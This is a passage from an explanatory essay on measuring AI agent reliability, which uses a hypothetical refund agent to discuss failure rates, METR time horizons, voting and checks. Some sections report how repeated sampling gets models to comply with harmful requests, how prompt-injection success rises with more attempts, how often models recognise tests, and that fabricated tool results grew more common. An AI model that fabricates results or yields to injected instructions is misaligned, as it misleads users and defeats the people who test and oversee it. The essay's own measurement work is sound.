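OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases. The replay correctly predicted that invented tool results would become about three times as common, but the browser trick was 21 times as frequent as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service.

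For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. But they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the team left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The rates also changed from week to week, and for a typical kind of misbehaviour they varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes in the instructions OpenAI gives the model.

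Replaying real conversations also makes models less likely to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from conventional test sets. Agents are harder to replay because their tools change the world around them. For coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original files and records. When a model tried to pick out the real run from a pair, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

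The refund shop could use the same technique whenever it considers a new model. Replaying last year's 100,000 cases would give it a year's worth of evidence in perhaps a few days, if it could imitate the order database and the payment system well enough. But even a replay with no serious failures would only rule out a rate of more than three a year. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting them, but this would again require knowing which conversations are risky.

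### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the fullest public record of failures during use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. If its rate were the same as that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%.

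Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost as far as the first of these distances. In June, Waymo (2026) compared its crashes over 220 million miles in five American cities with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the number of crashes avoided, from which we can estimate how many occurred.

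| Crashes over 220 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |

The last column is a 95% interval that treats the human figure as exact. Waymo has since extended the analysis to 270 million miles and reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

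On the roads where the cars drive, the differences in injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes are too large to be due to chance, even though there were few serious-injury crashes. Quartz (2026) also reports a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The right target is also uncertain because the death rate on city streets differs from the national rate. However, Waymo is adding more than 4 million miles a week, or over 200 million a year.

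The results may not apply in other places. Quartz reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and the human benchmarks on Waymo's safety hub are for surface streets, not motorways. Waymo has presumably also updated its software many times over these miles, so the record covers a series of versions. The newest version may be better than the average, or may have a new fault that has not yet caused a crash.

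Waymo could reach firm conclusions because injury crashes are fairly common and it had a human crash rate to compare against. The refund shop has neither advantage for its most serious failure. If its staff misdirected three refunds a year and the agent misdirects one in its first year, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why an attacker changes the failure rate

A failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs in normal use. When an attacker chooses the input, the risk depends on the highest value of v(x) among the inputs the attacker can find, rather than on the average. Suppose a certain wording makes the refund agent pay any account the writer names, and this wording occurs by accident in 1 in 10 million messages. With 100,000 cases a year, it would cause one accidental failure a century, but a fraudster who discovers it could use it fifty times in an evening.

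An attacker can sometimes get a model to comply with a harmful request just by repeating it. Angell and colleagues sent five open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74%. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

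AI developers now report how often attacks succeed as attempts increase. A common kind of attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

| Setting | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 200 succeeds |
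|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% |
| Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' chance of succeeding at least once would have passed 78.6% after only eight attempts. Some attacks were therefore probably much easier than others, just as an agent may always fail on certain tasks and never on the rest. No single rate describes the model, because it was also far safer in one setting than in another.

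Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's defences stopped 99.79% of automated prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so about one attack in 480 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 34% in 200 attempts and 88% in 1,000. The Opus results suggest that the real chances could be lower, but they could also be higher if attackers learn from each failure.

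For this reason, OpenAI also reports results for different numbers of attempts in tests where the attacker adapts over a conversation. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. These tests use deliberately difficult prompts and leave out the safeguards around the model, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

The shop therefore needs a separate limit for fraud that specifies a number of attempts. For a fraudster with 1,000 attempts to have less than a 1% chance of success, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance, assuming the attempts are independent. If a member of staff took over after a customer's tenth attempt, the limit per attempt would rise to about 1 in 1,000, as long as the fraudster could not open another account.

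## Whether agents' errors compound as the formula says

The formula for a chain of n actions, (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes a constant failure rate p, independent failures and no repairs. Real agents violate all three assumptions to some extent. Some violations make success on long tasks more likely than the formula predicts and others make it less likely, so only data can show how well the formula describes an agent.

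### LeCun's argument against language models

Sinha and colleagues cite a March 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula to argue that language models cannot produce long correct answers. An autoregressive model bases each token on those before it. LeCun assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the answer cannot return to that set. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

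Models now often write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then give a correct answer, so either e is tiny for them or errors don't compound as the formula says. One reply to LeCun is that most deviations are harmless. There are many ways to word a message to a customer, and a clumsy phrase does not change the refund. Another reply is that a model can detect and correct a mistake. If the refund agent opens the wrong order and finds another customer's name on it, it can search again.

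The formula can accommodate both replies. If a share r of errors does no lasting harm, then

probability that the chain succeeds = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

For 100 actions with a 1% error rate, success rises from 37% to 90% if r is 0.9. The curve still falls exponentially, so LeCun is right that any model with a constant rate of lasting errors will fail if the task is long enough, but that may be longer than any task people need done. Sinha and colleagues had models add up long lists of numbers in a single reply, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, this is about one lasting error in 10,000 steps. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps, or one lasting error in about 1,900.

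These replies do not establish whether the rate of lasting errors is constant. Researchers have mostly tested this with data on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The main source of such data is METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

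METR first has skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody succeeds, or nobody tries, an expert estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

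where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 59 minutes. Its chance of success was higher on shorter tasks, but reached 80% only on those that take a human about 15 minutes or less.

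### Ord's half-life, and why Ord gave it up

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant for every minute of human working time, success falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h).

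The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is the chain formula with length measured in minutes instead of actions. It would follow if a long task consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed.

With a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 as long, the 90% horizon 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's model predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated 0.25 times, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

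This model fit people less well. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the success rate might combine people of different abilities.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which have one more parameter:

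probability of success = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, for example, the hazard rate after 100 minutes is about a sixth of what it was after one minute.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for humans. Ord gave little weight to the better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The stronger evidence was that every model's k was significantly below 1. The improvement in models over the years came from the time scale, while k hardly changed.

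According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Hamilton reported shape values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, whereas Ord describes the values as clustered around 0.6. The descriptions overlap, but the difference matters a great deal for an agent that has to succeed 99% of the time.

### A 99% horizon of ten minutes or half a minute

The table shows what each curve implies for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

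| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 3 h 24 min | 6.5 min | 9% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 3 h | 7 min | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 h 11 min | 20 s | 30% |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, one whose hazard rate falls during a task will succeed more often on very long tasks than one whose hazard rate is constant, but less often on short tasks, because more of its failures come early. A task therefore has to be much shorter before that agent can be expected to finish it 99 times in 100.

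METR estimated the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to the last row. The constant-hazard model would put it more than three times as high. This estimate does not determine the 99% horizon, which also depends on the shape assumed for the curve between 80% and 99%. Ord reports that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of that under the log-logistic. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the fit, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

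The choice of curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant-hazard curve and METR's curve to results on mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave similar model rankings and similar horizons.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks. By the zero-failure rule, a model would have to complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time at that length. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in March, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

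### How firm the 50% horizon is

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With a constant hazard rate, that range alone would put the 99% horizon between about 5 minutes and nearly an hour.

After correcting a mistake that had raised some recent models' 50% horizons, METR examined how much its estimates depended on analysis choices in a March 2026 research note. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This was partly due to a few failures on very easy tasks, where METR's curve predicts almost certain success. A single failure on such a task can make the whole curve much flatter. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours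 to 9, although its results had only improved.

METR considered the selection of tasks a larger source of error than any choice of curve. Without the publicly available tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Task lengths were also imprecise, since about a fifth of individual human times were off by more than a factor of three. Correcting for this might lower the 12 hours to about 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR stressed that the correction was very uncertain.

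One of METR's alternative curves assumed that models fail 1 task in 200, however short the tasks are, which roughly matches research on people doing trivial work. Such a model would have no 99.9% time horizon. For the refund agent, which does short tasks under strict limits, that minimum failure rate would matter more than any time horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) questions whether a task's difficulty for AI models rises evenly with the time it takes humans. METR had assumed that this relation was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the re-analysis let it curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. The curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the baseline on all 12 of the paper's measures.

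The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate. If a model succeeded at 90% of 2-minute tasks, a constant rate would give it only a 21% chance of completing a 30-minute task. The flat stretch also means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches.

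METR added longer tasks the following month, and its results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and is the models' 50% horizon, their 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate and 2 minutes with a Weibull shape of 0.6. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, Ord's four-year delay would shrink to less than two years.

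The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can grade may therefore not apply to work like deciding whether to give a partial refund for a worn jacket.

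### When tasks differ in difficulty

In 2025, Ord had already raised another explanation for Hamilton's result. If some tasks are harder than others, the hazard rate can appear to fall even though it is constant within each task.

Suppose half of the shop's cases are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1% per action, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. Over 100 actions, the easy cases succeed 90% of the time and the hard ones 15%, for an average of 53%. Applying the average initial failure rate of 1% to every case would give only 37%.

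| Actions | Formula with the average rate | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 53% |
| 200 | 13% | 42% |

After 100 actions, 86% of the cases that haven't failed are easy ones, and the failure rate across all the remaining cases has dropped to 0.35% per action. The rate drops because hard cases tend to fail earlier, not because any case becomes safer. If the shop could recognise the hard cases and give them to staff, the agent would complete 90% of the rest.

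Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot rule this out. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, or Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. The same curves can arise even if the hazard rate rises within every task. Hamilton's shapes therefore describe how success falls across a collection of tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes more dependable as it works.

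Repeated runs confirm that METR's tasks vary in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been only about 60% if success depended only on task length and the runs were independent. The models behave somewhat like System A, which always fails on the same tasks.

### When one error leads to another

A different kind of dependence makes long chains less reliable. An error may make later errors more likely even if it does no lasting harm itself. For example, the agent may keep relying on a wrong note it made earlier.

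Suppose the refund agent has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error on each action and a 1% chance of a small slip. If slips have no consequences, it completes a 100-action case 90% of the time. If the first slip raises the chance of a fatal error to 1% for the rest of the case, it succeeds only 68% of the time. A test on five-action cases would hardly reveal the problem, since the success rate would be 99.5% if slips had no consequences and 99.4% if they did.

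For the same average error rate, clustering alone would leave more chains with no errors. Chains do worse here because the slips raise the average rate above what a short test measures.

Sinha and colleagues tested for this effect. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and on every turn asked them to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on single turns also fell. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so old mistakes did not automatically count again.

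The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models stayed almost perfectly accurate when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text also continue a pattern of mistakes.

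Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the context helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The task was artificial, though the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

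Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this form may be less of a concern than it was in 2025, but the result does not show that these models recover from every mistake. A model can easily ignore a wrong total earlier in a conversation if it only has to do one addition next, but a refund agent that has opened the wrong customer's account will see that customer's data in every later action.

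### A weak case for faster-than-exponential decline

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim that agents generally do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task. Short tasks took people up to 5 minutes and long ones 30 to 120 minutes.

Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the observed rate was 22.2%. They attribute the gap to errors that lead to further errors. The table shows the same calculation for all ten models, using their published success rates.

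| Model | Short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Result on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
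| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, so Qwen3 30B is an exception. Even its gap from the prediction could be due to chance, because its short-task result has a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points, and the prediction for long tasks could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 51%.

The factor of four is also doubtful, because the time a person takes on a task is a poor guide to how many actions an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. Consistent with this, their score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on the longest ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

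Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of attempts on short tasks and 25% on the longest. They see this as a sign of errors leading to more errors. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the beginning, since an agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

### When a longer task is harder from the start

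Zhao tested this possibility by having Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, carry out chains of small calculations. Each calculation multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. The short version of each chain had 24 steps, and the long version began with the same 24 and continued to step 48. The model attempted both versions of 100 chains, eight times each.

It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a later experiment with different settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued. These rates count only runs whose earlier steps were all correct, so earlier wrong answers can't explain the difference. The chain formula would be wrong here even with a separate failure rate for each step, because the rate for a step depends on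 how many steps come after it.

Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens. The effect was even larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, and the lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting up a long job may therefore help if a person or a program can confirm the intermediate result.

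The experiment also affects what can be inferred from METR's repeated runs. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because both require two hours of work without a failure. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

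In METR's newer data, the equivalent task for the median leading model was about 1 hour 26 minutes long. This suggests a rising hazard rate, the opposite of Hamilton's result. For nine of the ten leading models, the 95% interval excluded a constant rate. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten intervals excluded one.

Even the stronger result assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiment shows that the corresponding assumption can fail. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and the hazard rate appears to rise within a task even if it doesn't. METR's results record only whether an agent finished, so they can't distinguish a rising hazard rate from longer tasks being harder from the start. Zhao recommends that benchmarks use tasks with comparable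 beginnings and also record whether an agent is still on track at fixed points.

The refund shop could do this with little effort by recording whether the agent has identified the right customer after its fifth action. If the agent is wrong more often at that point in long cases than in short ones, the shop should not use results from short cases to predict results in long ones.

To test for payments to the wrong person, the shop needs 300,000 clean cases, or 6 million actions. If it instead tested only the four risky actions separately and multiplied the results, it would need 1.2 million clean trials of each to check it against its limit of 2.5 in a million, or 4.8 million trials in all. This would save a fifth of the actions, but it would miss any failure that occurs only in the middle of a long, confusing case.

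## Lowering the failure rate with checks, retries and votes

The shop can lower its agent's failure rate without waiting for a better model. It can run a step several times and compare the answers, check a payment before the money moves, or start again after a mistake. Any of these can make a reliable chain out of unreliable steps, provided the second attempt or the check doesn't fail on the same cases as the first attempt.

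### Two out of three

Suppose three copies of the agent each choose a payee, and the shop pays the account that at least two of them chose. Each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

If e is 1%, the vote is wrong 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,400 votes. With a vote on every action, a chain of 100 actions would succeed 97% of the time instead of 37%, but it would need three times as many calls to the model.

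The formula assumes that wrong copies always choose the same wrong account. If all three choose different accounts, no account has a majority and the shop can pass the case to staff. But voting does harm where the copies are usually wrong. If e is 60%, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

### Checks that miss errors and checks that reject good work

As with the grading program, m is the share of bad work that a check passes and f the share of good work that it rejects. Then

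probability of accepting bad work = e · m, and

probability of rejecting the work = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f.

If the agent chooses the wrong payee in 1 case in 1,000, it will cause 100 serious failures a year. If a check catches 99% of them and staff handle the rejected cases correctly, one failure a year remains, which just meets the owners' limit.

The check also rejects a fraction f of correct payments. If f is 2%, it sends about 2,000 correct payments a year to staff, which uses up the shop's whole allowance for needless handovers. Only about 1 in 21 rejected payments would be wrong.

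The shop could have the agent retry rejected cases instead. If every attempt is independent, this works almost as well, leaving 1.02 failures a year. But suppose the 100 wrong payments come from 100 messages that the agent always gets wrong, as System A would, and each check has an independent 1% chance of missing the error. With a limit of ten attempts per message, about ten wrong payments a year would get through. With no limit, all 100 eventually would, so the shop needs to cap the number of retries.

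A check can also miss the same kind of error every time. Suppose it compares the payee's account with the account that paid for the order. If the agent has opened another customer's order by mistake, the two accounts match and the check passes the payment. If ten of the 100 wrong payments a year arise this way, all ten get through, along with 1% of the other 90, so about eleven serious failures a year remain. Repeating the comparison with a second program would still leave ten. To catch those, the shop needs a check that uses different information, such as the account the customer logged in with.

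### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much voting can reduce errors under good conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks.

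The researchers made a separate call to a model for each move. Each call contained the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. It was wrong roughly once in 1,000 steps. At that rate, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves, according to the chain formula.

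For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one,

probability that the right answer wins = (1 − e)ᵏ / ((1 − e)ᵏ + eᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. Raising the required lead to four votes would make this about 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

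| Error rate of one answer | Lead needed for a 95% chance of no errors | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |

With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly. It needed at least 3.1 million answers, and Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

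Splitting the task into single moves was essential to keeping the cost down. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. By the paper's formula, a model with a 1% error rate would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per answer as with one, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000.

The errors were partly correlated, as more steps had two wrong answers in the first two votes than chance would explain. The researchers reduced the correlation by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were often a sign of confused reasoning. Move 10,241 still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers shown in the paper, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2.

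The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy determines one correct next move in every position, so a program can compare answers exactly, and the researchers could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. The moves are also about equally easy. The paper acknowledges that a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle without a model. By contrast, when a model decides on a partial refund for a worn jacket, two sensible answers may not match, and three matching answers may all be wrong.

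### Attempts on less regular work

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The solutions are far shorter, but some moves are much harder for a model than others. GPT-5.2 never completed the 255 moves with 15 pieces on each side, even with voting, but it succeeded in 96% of runs with 16 on each side.

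The larger puzzle was easier because the smaller one contained moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. On such a move, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If a single answer is right 40% of the time, the first answer to lead by three votes is right only 23% of the time.

In Pushkin and Abbé's method, the system accepts a move at once if all the first answers agree. If they disagree, it prompts the model to work out the next eight moves from both the current and the previous position, then tallies these longer answers for the disputed move. Looking ahead helps the model detect moves that lead nowhere. With this method, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 15 or 16 pieces a side and in 80% of runs with 17. But the prompt still contained the complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

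Meyerson and colleagues also had a model choose how to split up multiplications, with votes on both the splits and the answers. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

Shopping tasks are closer to the refund agent's work. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its record of a task as a tree. After a mistake, the agent returns to the point before its first wrong action and starts a new branch, so the failed steps stay out of its working record. On MemoryArena, a benchmark that includes shopping tasks, its success rate was on average 7.8 to 20.4 percentage points higher than those of the systems it was compared with. This is a large improvement, but the agent is still far from completing a million steps without an error.

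### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers once hoped to make ordinary software reliable by voting too. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Littlewood and Strigini point out that duplicating unreliable components can make hardware reliable, but that the calculations behind this ignore design faults. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

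Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed together.

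The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results after rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so keeping the teams apart did not make their errors independent.

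Voting still helped a good deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from these data that an average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and an average two-out-of-three vote on 0.0037%. This is a 19-fold improvement, compared with the nearly 480-fold improvement predicted by the formula for independent errors. In a second experiment, with 20 versions, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold depending on the test conditions, so an engineer can't assume a particular gain in advance.

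Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why even separately written programs fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and over all inputs

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

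The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one model. In every row of the table, a single answer is wrong 1% of the time on average.

| Where one answer goes wrong | Error rate of a two-out-of-three vote |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every message | 0.03% |
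| 10% of the time on 1 message in 10 | 0.28% |
| 50% of the time on 1 message in 50 | 1% |
| 80% of the time on 1 message in 80 | 1.12% |
| Always on 1 message in 100 | 1% |

Adding more versions lowers the failure rate slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which uses assumed input difficulties, a single version fails 2 times in 10,000. Getting the rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but 17 if the inputs were unequally difficult.

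### How often language models make the same mistake

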